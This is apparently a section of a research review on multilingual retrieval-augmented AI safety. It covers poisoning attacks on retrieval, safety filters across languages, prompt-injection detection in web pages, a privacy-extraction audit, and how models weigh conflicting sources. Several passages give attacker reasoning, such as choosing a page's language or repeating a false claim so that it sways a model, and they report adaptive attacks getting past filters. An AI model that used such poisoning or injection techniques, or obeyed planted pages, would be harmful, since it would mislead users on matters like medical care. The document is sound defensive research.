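In many laboratory attacks, the retriever passes whole documents straight to the model. Working systems often split pages into short passages before indexing them (*chunking*), then use a reranker to choose among the passages. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated three published attacks with both steps added.

When GPT-4o answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. The success rates of two newer attacks fell from 90% to 15% and from 94% to 32%.

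Chunking can separate the part of a document that attracts the retriever from the part that carries the false answer. Nie and colleagues measured the damage with a simple ratio:

signal kept = best similarity score of any chunk / similarity score of the whole document

For PoisonedRAG, the median ratio was 0.32 with chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words. A chunk needs an estimated ratio of about 0.7 to survive reranking. With chunks of 512 characters, the ratio was almost 0.4 higher, roughly at that level, so splitting alone would give less protection to systems that use longer chunks. The reranker is a separate obstacle because it ranks passages higher when they make sense by themselves and answer the question.

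Both obstacles hinder documents stuffed with text meant to raise their retrieval ranking. They should hinder the supplement page much less, because its claim that patients can stop injecting insulin after three weeks takes one sentence, fits in one chunk and directly answers the woman's question.

An attacker who plans for chunking and reranking can overcome them. Nie and colleagues designed an attack for a system that uses both, and it succeeded 92% of the time in the same test. In their main set-up, the attacker had open models similar to the target's, which would be harder to arrange against a commercial product whose components are secret. All their datasets were in English.

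Mixed retrieval, which combines embeddings with keyword search, has a similar record. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested 50 attacks on a collection of about 68,000 posts from a computer security forum. Each attack used a pair of documents and needed both in the top five. The retriever scored every document as

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

With embeddings alone (α = 1), 19 of the 50 attacks got both documents into the top five. With α at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, none did. When Thornton designed attacks for both kinds of search at once, between 20% and 44% succeeded. However, he ran those attacks on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where a planted page has far fewer competitors.

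Because the attack requires two documents, the defence looks stronger than it would be against a simple false page. The seller needs only one page, and with embeddings alone, at least one of the pair reached the top five in 36 of the 50 attacks.

In Thornton's Wikipedia tests, both planted documents reached the top five results in all 25 trials, with or without keyword search. He still reports a success rate of 0%, because the documents also appeared for harmless questions and his definition of success required them to stay hidden. For the supplement case, the results are more worrying than a 0% success rate makes them look, because the seller has no reason to hide the page and would be glad if it appeared for every question about diabetes.

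Mixed retrieval tends to favour pages in the user's own language, so it may be a stronger barrier to a Portuguese page. This is still a guess, because Thornton tested only English collections.

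## Do safety filters miss harmful text in languages other than English?

Safety filters usually miss more harmful text in other languages than in English. Depending on the filter, the drop from its English score ranges from almost nothing to more than half. The language a filter has to handle depends on whether it checks the question, the page or the answer. In the supplement example, a filter on the question or the answer has to handle Finnish, and a filter on the page has to handle Portuguese. An operator can find out which languages its users write in, but the pages could be in any language.

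### How developers train a filter and set its threshold

Most recent filters are language models that developers have trained further on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 languages in *PolyGuard*, including Portuguese and Swedish but not Finnish. Their filter judges both questions and answers, and they trained it on 1.91 million question-answer pairs. About three-quarters of the pairs are machine translations of an English collection. Language models labelled the type of harm in the English versions, and the researchers copied those labels to the translations. The rest are real chatbot conversations labelled by GPT-4o.

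Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, trained a filter that looks for hidden instructions in web pages. They used pairs consisting of an attacked page (x⁺) and a copy of the same page without the hidden instructions (x⁻). For each pair, training minimises

loss = ½ [ln(1 + e^(−f(x⁺))) + ln(1 + e^(f(x⁻)))] + λ ln(1 + e^(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

Here f is the filter's score for a page, and a score above 0 means the page is more likely attacked than clean. The part in square brackets is small when the attacked page scores high and the clean one scores low. The last part is small when the attacked page outscores its clean copy by clearly more than the margin m. For text, the researchers set λ to 0.75 and m to 0.5. If the attacked page scores 1 and the clean copy 0.8, the loss is about 1.38. If the clean copy scores −2 instead, the loss falls to about 0.28.

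The pairs should also stop the filter from judging a page by its language. If most of the Portuguese pages in the training data were clean, a filter might learn that Portuguese text is safe. It can't learn this when every attacked Portuguese page comes with a clean Portuguese copy. But the pairs don't help with languages missing from the data.

The developers then choose a *threshold*, the score above which the filter blocks a page. At the main threshold in BrowseSafe++, the filter flagged 7.4% of clean pages in Markdown, a simplified text format, and caught about 94% of the attacked ones. At a stricter threshold it flagged only 0.9% of clean pages but caught about 84% of attacks. (The two detection rates are worked out from the published scores.)

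The stricter threshold is tempting because attacks are presumably rare. If one page in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, the main threshold produces about 79 false alarms for every attack it catches, and the stricter one produces about 11.

### Why filters miss more in some languages

A filter threshold chosen on English text can be wrong for another language. Suppose a filter scores pages for harm from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. A harmful English page scores 0.9, but its Swahili translation scores 0.7 because the model was trained on little Swahili text and its predictions are less certain. The filter therefore blocks only the English page. A lower threshold for Swahili would fix this, but developers would need labelled examples of both harmful and harmless Swahili pages to set it properly.

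Labelled examples for training filters are often missing in languages other than English. Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages because no translation models were good enough to produce the training data. Meta's Llama Guard, a widely used family of filters, supports eight languages, which *PL-Guard* (2025) lists as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Going by that list, Llama Guard could check the Portuguese supplement page but not the Finnish answer.

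A filter trained on examples translated from English learns what English speakers write when they insult, threaten or defraud someone, but not the slang, euphemisms and local references that people use in Polish or Yoruba. A seller in Finland, for example, could describe a fake cure in words that never appear in a translation from English.

Translation can also lose some of the meaning. Kumar and colleagues had native or fluent speakers check 50 texts in each language. The speakers gave the translations an average of 81 points out of 100, and they nearly always judged a text's harmfulness the same way before and after translation, though their judgments matched least closely for Japanese. But the speakers agreed only moderately with one another about which texts were harmful, so even the English labels depend a good deal on judgment.

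Translation is much less reliable for some smaller languages. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) translated safety rules into 11 African languages with Google Translate and scored the translations automatically. The average score was 93% for Swahili, 43% for Igbo and 0% for Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia. They dropped Tumbuka and kept only 98 of the 388 Igbo test items.

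### Why training on English still helps

Multilingual models, like multilingual embeddings, represent a text and its translations similarly. A filter built on such a model that learns to separate harmful from harmless text in English can therefore partly work in languages for which it had no labelled examples.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, found signs of this sharing inside language models, which process text through a stack of layers. They strengthened and weakened each layer and counted how often the model still responded safely to harmful questions in 18 languages. In one Llama model, the eighth layer affected safety in many of the languages, while layers 12 to 14 did so mainly in Japanese and Korean. The experiment tested the models' own responses, not filters, so it only indirectly supports this explanation of how filters behave.

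The tests by Kumar and colleagues show how much the transfer varies. They report *F1*, which combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1, out of 100, on MultiJail, a set of questions designed to draw harmful answers from a chatbot.

| Filter | English | Other languages |
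|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (larger Qwen version) | 94 | 86 |
| MD Judge | 91 | 38 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 91 | 80 |
| DuoGuard | 89 | 42 |
| Google's moderation service | 83 | 81 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 83 | 67 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 | 78 |

MD Judge and Aegis-Defensive score the same in English, but in other languages MD Judge loses more than half of its score and Aegis-Defensive loses about an eighth. An operator who compared them only in English would not see this difference.

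PolyGuard did not lead outside English on another set of questions, XSafety. Its score fell from 72 in English to 35 in other languages, where Google's service scored highest with only 42. GPT-4o labeled which questions in both sets were harmful, so some of the filters' apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

A safety filter can miss most toxic posts even in a language it officially supports. Llama Guard 3 caught only 11.5% of the toxic posts in a Thai collection, although Thai is one of its eight supported languages. It also did badly in English, catching 27% in one collection and 40% in another, and it caught 54% in a Portuguese one. The collections contain different posts, so language explains only part of the difference. Llama Guard 3 seems poorly suited to detecting ordinary online abuse in any language.

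Some filters also score lower on text that mixes languages. When researchers rewrote English questions in a mix of languages, MD Judge's score fell from 91 to 50 and PolyGuard's from 94 to 89, while Llama Guard 3's stayed at 80.

### How an average hides a weak language

A single score for "multilingual" performance can hide a very weak language. Suppose a company tests a page filter on 1,000 harmful pages, with these invented results:

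| Page language | Harmful pages | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Portuguese | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Swahili | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 947 | 94.7% |

The company can truthfully advertise an overall detection rate of nearly 95%, and that rate would still be 94.1% if the filter missed every Swahili page. Averaging the three languages equally gives 71%, which is low enough to suggest a problem. The 30% detection rate for Swahili is based on only 20 pages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

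### Tests in ten African languages

Abdullahi and colleagues tested 15 models in languages that most safety tests leave out. They started with questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other specialists in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a suitable answer. Other models then wrote short conversations in which an AI assistant either followed the rules or broke at least one of them, and the filter had to tell whether the assistant had followed them. The study tested only the filtering of answers and did not involve search or web pages.

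The table gives F1 for some of the models. The African-language scores cover ten languages together.

| Model | Conversation and rules in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |
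| Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| NeMoGuard | 37 | 2 | 1 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when the conversation was in an African language. None of them had trained on examples of this task in those languages, so the scores in the 80s show that much of what they learned elsewhere carries over. Eleven of the 15 did better when the rules stayed in English than when the researchers translated them too.

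The test's design suggests that about half of the conversations break a rule. If so, a filter that flagged every conversation would get an F1 of 67, so the scores in the 60s are worse than they look. PolyGuard, the one model that scored higher in African languages than in English, scored below 67 in all three columns. PolyGuard, CultureGuard, Llama Guard 3 and NeMoGuard also work from fixed categories of harm, while this test uses rules written for each question, which partly explains their poor scores in English.

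With English rules, the models misjudged 19% of Swahili conversations and 41% of Ewe ones. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute the higher error rate in Ewe to how little Ewe the models have learned. This is plausible, especially since the Ewe translations scored very well on the automated quality check. But no Ewe speaker reviewed the translations, so some of the errors could come from bad translations that the check missed.

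When the rules and the conversation were in the same language, the error rate was highest in Nyanja, at 44%, but this figure is based on only 39 test items.

### The August 2026 privacy audit

None of these tests included a search. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, put filters into a full RAG system and asked it questions in five languages. They were studying private data, so, unlike in the supplement case, the documents were trustworthy and the person asking was the attacker.

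The experiment used 100 English documents created for it, such as workplace emails and medical notes, each containing one invented personal detail. The detail was an email address, phone number or nine-digit identifier in 60 documents, and a name or postal address in the other 40. The attacker already knew something that identified the document, such as a project name or case number, and tried to get the personal detail.

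The researchers wrote three questions for each document. One asked for the detail directly, one asked for a summary that repeated all names exactly, and one gave an example of the desired reply first. They then used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to translate the questions into Chinese, German, Arabic and Swahili, which made 1,500 questions in all.

The system worked in four steps:

1. The same Qwen model judged whether to block the question. Its instructions and examples were in English, and it did not see any documents.
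2. BGE-M3, the multilingual retriever discussed earlier, selected five documents.
3. Qwen wrote an answer in the language of the question.
4. A simple pattern-matching filter stopped answers containing anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or a nine-digit identifier.

The pattern filter worked in every language, because a phone number looks much the same in a Swahili answer as in an English one. None of the 60 documents containing details with a fixed pattern, such as phone numbers, leaked them. Names and postal addresses have no fixed pattern, so the comparison between languages depends on the 40 documents that contain those. A document counts as leaking if the answer to any of its three questions revealed the detail.

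| Question language | Documents leaking without the question filter | Questions blocked by the question filter | Documents leaking with both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| Chinese | 25 of 40 | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| German | 31 of 40 | 96% | 0 of 40 |
| Arabic | 30 of 40 | 96% | 3 of 40 |
| Swahili | 17 of 40 | 77% | 7 of 40 |

Without the question filter, questions in English were the most dangerous. The retriever found the right document less often for translated questions, partly because Qwen had garbled the project name or case number in more than a quarter of them. The model also repeated the planted detail less often in its answers to translated questions.

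With the question filter switched on, only Arabic and Swahili questions caused leaks. Seventeen documents could leak to someone asking in Swahili, and the filter let through at least one leaking question for seven of them (41%). For Arabic, it did so for three of 30 documents (10%). Because the samples are small, the plausible ranges are wide and overlap, at 22% to 64% for Swahili and 4% to 26% for Arabic.

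The 77% block rate overstates how well the Swahili filter worked, because an attacker can try all three questions and needs only one to get through.

Li and colleagues tried two remedies. Translating the Swahili questions back into English before judging them lowered the block rate to 71%. Giving Qwen its instructions and examples in Swahili left the rate at 75%. They argue that the first translation had already removed the wording that made a question look suspicious, while the answering model could still infer what the person wanted because it had the retrieved document. The experiment can't confirm this, because Qwen did all the translating and judging. Many of the direct Chinese and German questions also came out as fragments of fewer than 30 characters, yet the filter stopped every leaking question in those languages.

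Mistral-7B-Instruct, a different small model, blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 questions when given the same English instructions. Even if both misses were in Swahili, it blocked more than 99% of the Swahili questions.

Another model blocked nearly all of the same questions under the same instructions, so neither the Swahili nor the English instructions made the failure inevitable. This seriously weakens the general claim that filters with English instructions fail in low-resource languages. The remaining finding is narrower and concerns one Qwen model judging questions it had translated itself.

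Mistral's result doesn't prove that a good Swahili filter exists, though. All 1,500 questions were attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would have stopped them all. Nobody tested whether Mistral also blocks harmless Swahili questions, which would make the tool unusable for Swahili speakers.

Native speakers might also write very different questions from Qwen's translations. A clearly worded Swahili request could be easier for the filter to recognise and more likely to retrieve the right document.

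### Filters that check pages

PolyGuard, UbuntuGuard and the privacy audit mostly measure how well filters work on questions and answers. Filtering questions can't protect the woman in Finland, because her question is harmless. Results for question filters also don't apply easily to web pages, because a page can have one harmful sentence among thousands of words and is full of legitimate instructions such as "click here" and "enter your address".

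The audit offers weak evidence that giving the filter the matching document helps. Li and colleagues took 17 Arabic and Swahili questions that had got past a version of the filter whose instructions were in the user's language. When they added the matching document, the filter blocked 15 of them. But they picked the right document by hand and again tested no harmless questions, so this is far from a working defence.

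BrowseSafe++ provides the most useful evidence on web pages. It contains 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean pages. Of the attacks, 32,187 are hidden instructions from live websites that a commercial browsing agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers replaced private details on the pages but left the hidden instructions unchanged. The table shows the number of attacked pages and hidden instructions in some of the languages. A page or instruction in two languages is counted under both.

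| Language | Pages | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 29,999 | 34,457 |
| Russian | 3,210 | 708 |
| Spanish | 2,338 | 1,475 |
| Portuguese | 1,674 | 670 |
| Chinese | 1,486 | 340 |
| Arabic | 430 | 68 |
| Hindi | 365 | 18 |
| Finnish | 16 | 1 |
| Swahili | 1 | 0 |

Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba don't appear in the collection. In its test set, 91% of the hidden instructions are at least partly in English, so a filter that caught all of those and missed every other one would still detect 91% of the total. The headline scores, which reach an F1 of 98 on pages in their original HTML format, therefore show that the filter is good at finding English instructions, but show little about how well it works in other languages.

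The counts don't measure how common such attacks are in each language. Pages became candidates if an existing filter had flagged them or they matched one of 25 text patterns. Each candidate then needed at least four of six votes from three language models to be counted as containing a real attack. If those models are bad at recognising instructions in Finnish, the attacks they miss never enter the collection.

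In 24% of the pairs, the hidden instruction and the page share no language, and most of these are English instructions on pages in another language. This may help defenders, because a filter trained on English can recognise an English command on a Portuguese page. Writing the command in Swahili might hide it from the filter, but the experiments by Vo and colleagues suggest that some models would then be less likely to follow it.

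General-purpose models can also detect attacked pages, but with more false alarms. GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of them but also flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5% of the clean pages but missed roughly a fifth of the attacked ones.

Attackers can also rewrite their instructions until an attack works. Chen and colleagues put their filter in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and allowed the attacker up to 64 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the filter.

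The supplement page has no hidden instructions, so this filter would be right to pass it in any language. To stop the page, a filter would need to recognise that the claim about insulin is false. UbuntuGuard's rules come closer to this because they cover health misinformation and expert advice, but Abdullahi and colleagues applied them to an assistant's replies, not to web pages. The example at the start assumes a 90% chance of passing the filters, which may well be too low for a plain false claim.

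## Which source does the model believe when pages in different languages disagree?

Suppose the Portuguese page passes the filters and reaches the model together with the Finnish nurse's page, which contradicts it. The model can follow one page, blend them, or tell the woman that the pages disagree.

Most experiments on this choice give the pages directly to the model, so they measure only the last factor in the chance of harm, whether a page affects the answer once the model has it.

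### A local page against a foreign one

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, invented a festival on another planet and a war between two families, so that models could not answer from memory. They prepared two accounts of each, which agreed on some facts, contradicted each other on others and left some out. They machine-translated everything into English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus received the two accounts, usually in different languages, and a question in one of the five languages.

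Overall, 42% of the answers followed the page in the question's language and 30% followed the page in the other language. Just under 9% used both, which was the result the researchers wanted, and about 20% matched neither. The preference depended heavily on the kind of question, as the table shows.

| Kind of question | Followed the page in the question's language | Followed the foreign page |
|---|---|---|
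| Broad ("tell me everything about the festival") | 57% | 25% |
| About a fact on which the pages contradict each other | 35% | 12% |
| About a fact that only one page contains | 41% | 40% |
| Naming both contradictory answers and asking which is right | 29% | 28% |
| Neutral question about the war | 45% | 34% |
| Leading question about the war | 43% | 36% |

When the pages contradicted each other, models followed the local one about three times as often, but a page's language made almost no difference when only that page had the answer. The preference also disappeared when the question named both possible answers, perhaps because the model then had to look for each of them.

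Sharma and colleagues machine-translated the answers back into English and scored many of them by matching keywords, so some answers that matched neither page may be translation errors. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

A newer experiment with real text had broadly similar results. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but that the matching English article lacked. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, both articles and asked about the missing fact in English and in the other language. For each model, they kept only facts from after its training data ended, and only questions it got wrong without the articles.

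The commercial models used the foreign article about equally well regardless of the question's language. Three small open models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English. Aya-Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use, had the largest gap.

The researchers then put a false version of each fact into the English article, such as a changed date or name, and repeated the questions. This time the answers depended strongly on the question's language. Questions in Korean tended to get the true version from the Korean article, while questions in English tended to get the false one.

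This second result shows that the preference for local pages does not depend on whether they are true. It protects the woman in Finland if the nurse is right and the seller writes in Portuguese, but it favors the seller's page if the seller writes in Finnish and the only correction is in Portuguese.

### The page against the model's memory

The Portuguese page also competes with what the model learned in training. Even if the training data never mentioned the supplement by name, it surely included the fact that people with type 1 diabetes need insulin.

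Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, measured how often a single contrary passage overrides a model's correct answer. They asked six models questions in ten languages without any documents. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with a passage in the same language that supported a wrong answer. The models kept the right answer 13% of the time on questions about specific people, places and works, and 28% of the time on yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning.

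"Can this supplement replace my insulin?" is closer to the second kind. A model's knowledge of insulin is presumably firmer than its knowledge of most entities in this test, some of which were obscure, so it may resist more than 28% of the time. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the models easier to sway. Even so, a model's memory looks like weak protection when nothing else it reads contradicts the page.

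### Whether the model mentions the disagreement

A warning that the sources conflict would at least give the woman a reason to ask her doctor. In the largest test of this, models almost never gave such a warning.

In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid two contradictory sentences in a collection of real news articles. One article might name John Delcroft as the original lead singer of an invented band called Cinderfax, and another John Ashwren. The collections ranged from about 1,000 to 25,000 words and mixed two of five languages (Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish). The researchers asked 12 models who the singer was, repeating the question in each of the five languages.

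At each text length, every model answered 2,400 questions about two sentences in different languages that gave conflicting names. With 1,000 words of text, the best model gave both names in 23 of its 2,400 answers, and GPT-5.2 never did. The results were just as poor when both sentences were in the same language, so the difference in language doesn't explain why the models missed the conflict.

This is partly because each question ended with a request to answer with only the full name, which makes a model less likely to add that the sources disagree. When the researchers removed that sentence, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of 3,000 short tests, and GPT-5-nano did so in 12% of short tests but only 0.4% of long ones. The researchers also set the reasoning models to reason as little as possible. A commercial search tool that allows longer answers and more reasoning would probably report more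 of the conflicts than the models did in the main tests, though it might still miss most of them.

A small model can detect many conflicts between documents when prompted to report them. In *X-MADAM-RAG*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) built 300 test questions with short Chinese and English documents that agreed, contradicted each other or covered only one language. They used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they gave it all the documents at once and asked for an answer and a note of any conflict, it detected 74% of the conflicts.

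They then tried to improve on this with a more elaborate method:

1. The model reads each document separately and extracts one candidate answer.
2. If the extraction fails, a repair step searches the document and the model's output again.
3. A fixed rule groups matching candidates, whatever their language.
4. One group produces a direct answer, several groups produce a list of the conflicting answers, and no group produces a refusal to answer.

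This recognised every conflict and got 97% of the answers right. But the documents contained stock phrases such as "the answer is", and a simple program that searched for those phrases got 100% without a language model. The researchers therefore rewrote the documents in more natural prose and retested 100 of the questions.

| Method | Correct, original documents | Correct, natural prose |
|---|---|---|
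| All documents in one prompt | 87% | 65% |
| Same, with documents grouped by language | 89% | 68% |
| X-MADAM-RAG | 97% | 30% |
| Search for stock phrases, no language model | 100% | 0% |
| X-MADAM-RAG's last steps, given the right candidates | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that the grouping rule worked perfectly when the researchers supplied the candidates, so the model must have failed to extract them from ordinary sentences. The method named fewer answers that no document supported (5%, compared with 19% for the single prompt), but it missed most of the correct ones.

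Kang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the method as a diagnostic tool. The 30% figure is the relevant one for web pages, which rarely contain phrases like "the answer is". Their results also suggest that a small model struggles to find claims in ordinary text, but that comparing claims is easy once a system has found them.

### Why it is harder to reason across languages

A model may favour the local page partly because it has more trouble working with the foreign one. The XRAG benchmark by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation, although its pages complement each other and never conflict.

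One question asks, in German, whether Germany or the United States won its first gold medal earlier at the 2024 Olympics. A German article gives the time of one win and an English article gives the other, so the model must use both. The model also receives six articles on similar topics that don't help. There are 300 such questions each in German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic.

GPT-4o, the best of five models, answered 57.6% correctly on average. The researchers then replaced one part of the task at a time with English:

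- With the question in English, accuracy was 58.3%.
- With the two useful articles in English as well, it was 61.2%.
- With everything in English, it was 61.6%.

Most of the gain came from translating the articles, so the model's main difficulty was combining information across languages. Writing the answer in German or Arabic reduced accuracy only a little. But the whole gap was only four points for GPT-4o, and part of it could be chance. The gap was larger for Mistral-large, especially in Arabic, where accuracy was 32% with mixed languages and 44% in English.

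In a simpler test, Jang and colleagues replaced an English passage with the same passage in the question's language. The answers became more accurate, and the model was much more likely to reply in the user's language.

To notice that the Portuguese seller and the Finnish nurse disagree, a model has to find the relevant claim on each page and compare the two, much as in the Olympics question. If it does this less well across languages, it may take whichever claim is easiest to extract, which will often be the one in Finnish.

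### Which foreign languages have an advantage

To separate the effect of language from everything else about a sentence, Östling and Kurfalı ran every test twice and swapped the languages of the two contradictory sentences the second time. If a model gives the name from the Chinese sentence both times, language decided the result, but if it gives "Delcroft" both times, something else did, such as the sound of the name.

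They report that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but this seems to be an arithmetic slip. They divided their largest count for one pair of languages (97, for English and Russian with GPT-5-mini) by 1,200, which is the number of comparisons for all ten pairs together. Each pair had only 120 comparisons, so language decided 81% of those between English and Russian for that model.

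When the published counts for the longest texts are added up, language determined the answer in 54% of all comparisons for GPT-5.2 and 53% for GPT-5-mini. The lowest share was 10%, for Yi-1.5, which often found neither name. A model can switch answers by chance when the text changes, so not all of these cases reflect a preference.

The table shows how often each language won in the cases that language decided, for GPT-5.2 and the longest texts.

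| Language of the sentence | Asked in Chinese | Asked in German | Asked in English | Asked in Russian | Asked in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 69% | 26% | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| German | 58% | 82% | 68% | 48% | 56% |
| English | 88% | 90% | 97% | 89% | 87% |
| Russian | 9% | 15% | 20% | 67% | 11% |
| Turkish | 28% | 25% | 23% | 20% | 70% |

Every language did best when the question was in that language, as in the two experiments described earlier. But English did very well whatever language the question was in. When the question was in Turkish, Turkish sentences won 70% of their contests and English sentences won 87%.

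Other models favoured other languages. GPT-5-nano chose Turkish over English 45 times and English over Turkish 5 times, while GPT-5.2, from the same company, chose English 71 times and Turkish 5. Across all 12 models, Russian sentences were chosen less often than sentences in every other language, even though the models had no general trouble finding answers in Russian text. In the longest texts, the models tended to choose Chinese.

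Östling and Kurfalı have no explanation for the pattern. The size of the training data doesn't account for it, since Turkish often beat English. The alphabet doesn't either, since Chinese and Russian, both written in non-Latin scripts, ended up at opposite ends of the ranking. All the articles were originally in English and the surnames sound English, which may have helped English sentences.

Sharma and colleagues found a simpler order of preference when neither page was in the question's language. Models followed the English page 49% of the time, the German page 44%, and the Chinese, Hindi and Arabic pages between 40% and 42%. The researchers conclude that models favour high-resource languages. The advantage of English seems fairly clear in their data, but Chinese, Hindi and Arabic differ very little.

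Zhao and colleagues argue that which source a model believes depends on the type of question. In their tests, passages in high-resource languages were more persuasive on questions that need reasoning, and those in closely related languages on questions about particular people and things. However, they class Bengali as a high-resource language in one part of the paper and a lower-resource one in another, so the finding about reasoning questions is hard to rely on.

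The studies agree that pages in the question's language have an advantage, but they don't agree on how the other languages rank. Among those, English is the best guess for a large OpenAI model, but someone would have to test any other model.

### What this means for an attacker

The seller does best in a data void, where nothing else the model has retrieved contradicts the Portuguese page. The page's language is then only a small disadvantage, at least with a strong commercial model. An irrelevant Finnish page about storing insulin doesn't protect the user, because it contains no competing claim.

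*Faux Polyglot*'s results on contradictory facts suggest that, with a good Finnish page available, the model would follow the nurse about three times as often as the seller. But the woman asks whether the supplement can replace her insulin, and this could weaken that protection because her question already contains the seller's claim. With leading questions, the local page's advantage was only 43% to 36%. Those questions concerned opinions about an invented war, so they are a loose guide to medical ones.

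The seller can respond by changing the page's language. Machine translation makes a Finnish version almost free, and the preference for local pages would then no longer favour the nurse. But Finnish readers, doctors and regulators would be more likely to see the claim, and could recognise and report it. An English version avoids some of that attention. If the tool runs on a model like GPT-5.2, English text may also influence the answer more than Finnish text, even when the question is in Finnish. English pages also have an advantage in retrieval when a tool adds English queries.

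Östling and Kurfalı warn that someone spreading disinformation could choose which language to write in based on the model, the users' language and the language of the accurate sources. They also cite earlier work in which models tended to believe a claim that appeared several times, so an attacker might gain more by publishing five versions of a claim than by finding the ideal language for one.

None of the tests of invented or false facts used Finnish or Portuguese, and the false claims were mostly names, dates and small details. A model may be less likely to accept a dangerous medical claim than an incorrect name for a singer.

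### Honest disagreement and planted falsehood

Pages in different languages also disagree for legitimate reasons. Spanish and Moroccan writers, for example, may disagree about who should own Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, without either side planting harmful pages.

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where pages in different languages disagree. Its benchmark, BordIRlines, contains 720 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages about who owns 251 disputed territories. The questions come from a dataset introduced in *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), and the 2024 study adds ten Wikipedia passages to each. The researchers compared answers based on passages in the question's language with answers based on passages in all the relevant languages.

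Giving the models passages in more languages generally made their answers more consistent across question languages. Command-R gave matching answers 64% of the time without any passages, 74% with passages in the question's language and 79% with passages in several languages. GPT-4o became slightly less consistent with passages in the question's language alone, falling from 80% to 77%. A separate score measures how much the answers favour the country whose language the question is in. With passages in several languages, this score fell from 28.7 to 5.9 for Command-R and from 23.6 to 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

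When the researchers supplied passages only in a language other than the question's, the models tended to switch to the other side, so their answers depended strongly on whose pages they were given. On Crimea, for example, GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia's claim without any passages but consistently favoured Ukraine's with them, because most of the retrieved passages supported Ukraine.

The question's language can also affect how a model reads a single page. GPT-4o received the same neutral English passage with questions in several languages about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim. It used the passage to support Vietnam's claim when asked in Vietnamese and China's when asked in Chinese.

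Li and colleagues suggest that fears about conflicting sources may be overstated, at least for sources as reliable as Wikipedia. The conclusion fits their results but doesn't transfer well to the open web. Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, and an automated check found that only about a fifth of the retrieved passages directly discussed who owned the territory, so many questions may have involved little real conflict. In *Where's Waldo?*, where the researchers made sure that two Wikipedia articles disagreed, the question's language mattered a great deal.

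Consistency is also an incomplete goal, because the most consistent answers came from using only English passages for everyone, which leaves out what other communities have written. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reports that having the model weigh opposing arguments raised GPT-4o's scores on these disputes by 15% and 19.6%. Those scores measure agreement with the country that controls the territory, so they don't show whether the model treated the other claim fairly.

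Any simple rule for settling disagreements treats the seller and an honest minority in similar ways, as the table shows for some obvious candidates.

| Rule for the model | Effect on the supplement page | Effect on honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer pages in the user's language | It loses to the nurse's page until the seller translates it | Each community mostly hears its own side |
| Prefer English pages | It loses to any English correction, but an English version gains | Local accounts lose influence |
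| Ignore claims that appear in only one language | The model drops it until the seller translates it | True facts known only locally disappear |
| Report every disagreement | It becomes one side of a debate about insulin | Readers learn about both claims |

Ignoring claims found in only one language could do a lot of damage. Every fact that Ki and colleagues collected for their first test appeared in another language's Wikipedia but was missing from the English article. A rule requiring confirmation in English would discard all of these facts along with the supplement page.

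Reporting every disagreement suits a territorial dispute, where a reader needs to know that more than one government claims the land, but not the insulin question. The answer "some sources recommend stopping insulin after three weeks, while others disagree" accurately summarizes the two pages, but a reader who stopped taking insulin because of it could die.

To treat the two cases differently, a model would have to weigh who makes each claim and what evidence supports it. Most of these experiments give it little chance to do so, because they present both accounts as equally credible and count recognising the conflict as success. Östling and Kurfalı describe earlier research that did vary the sources' credibility and found that repetition could lead models to prefer a claim from an unreliable source over one from a highly credible source.

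## Does language change whether the model fetches, repeats or obeys harmful material?

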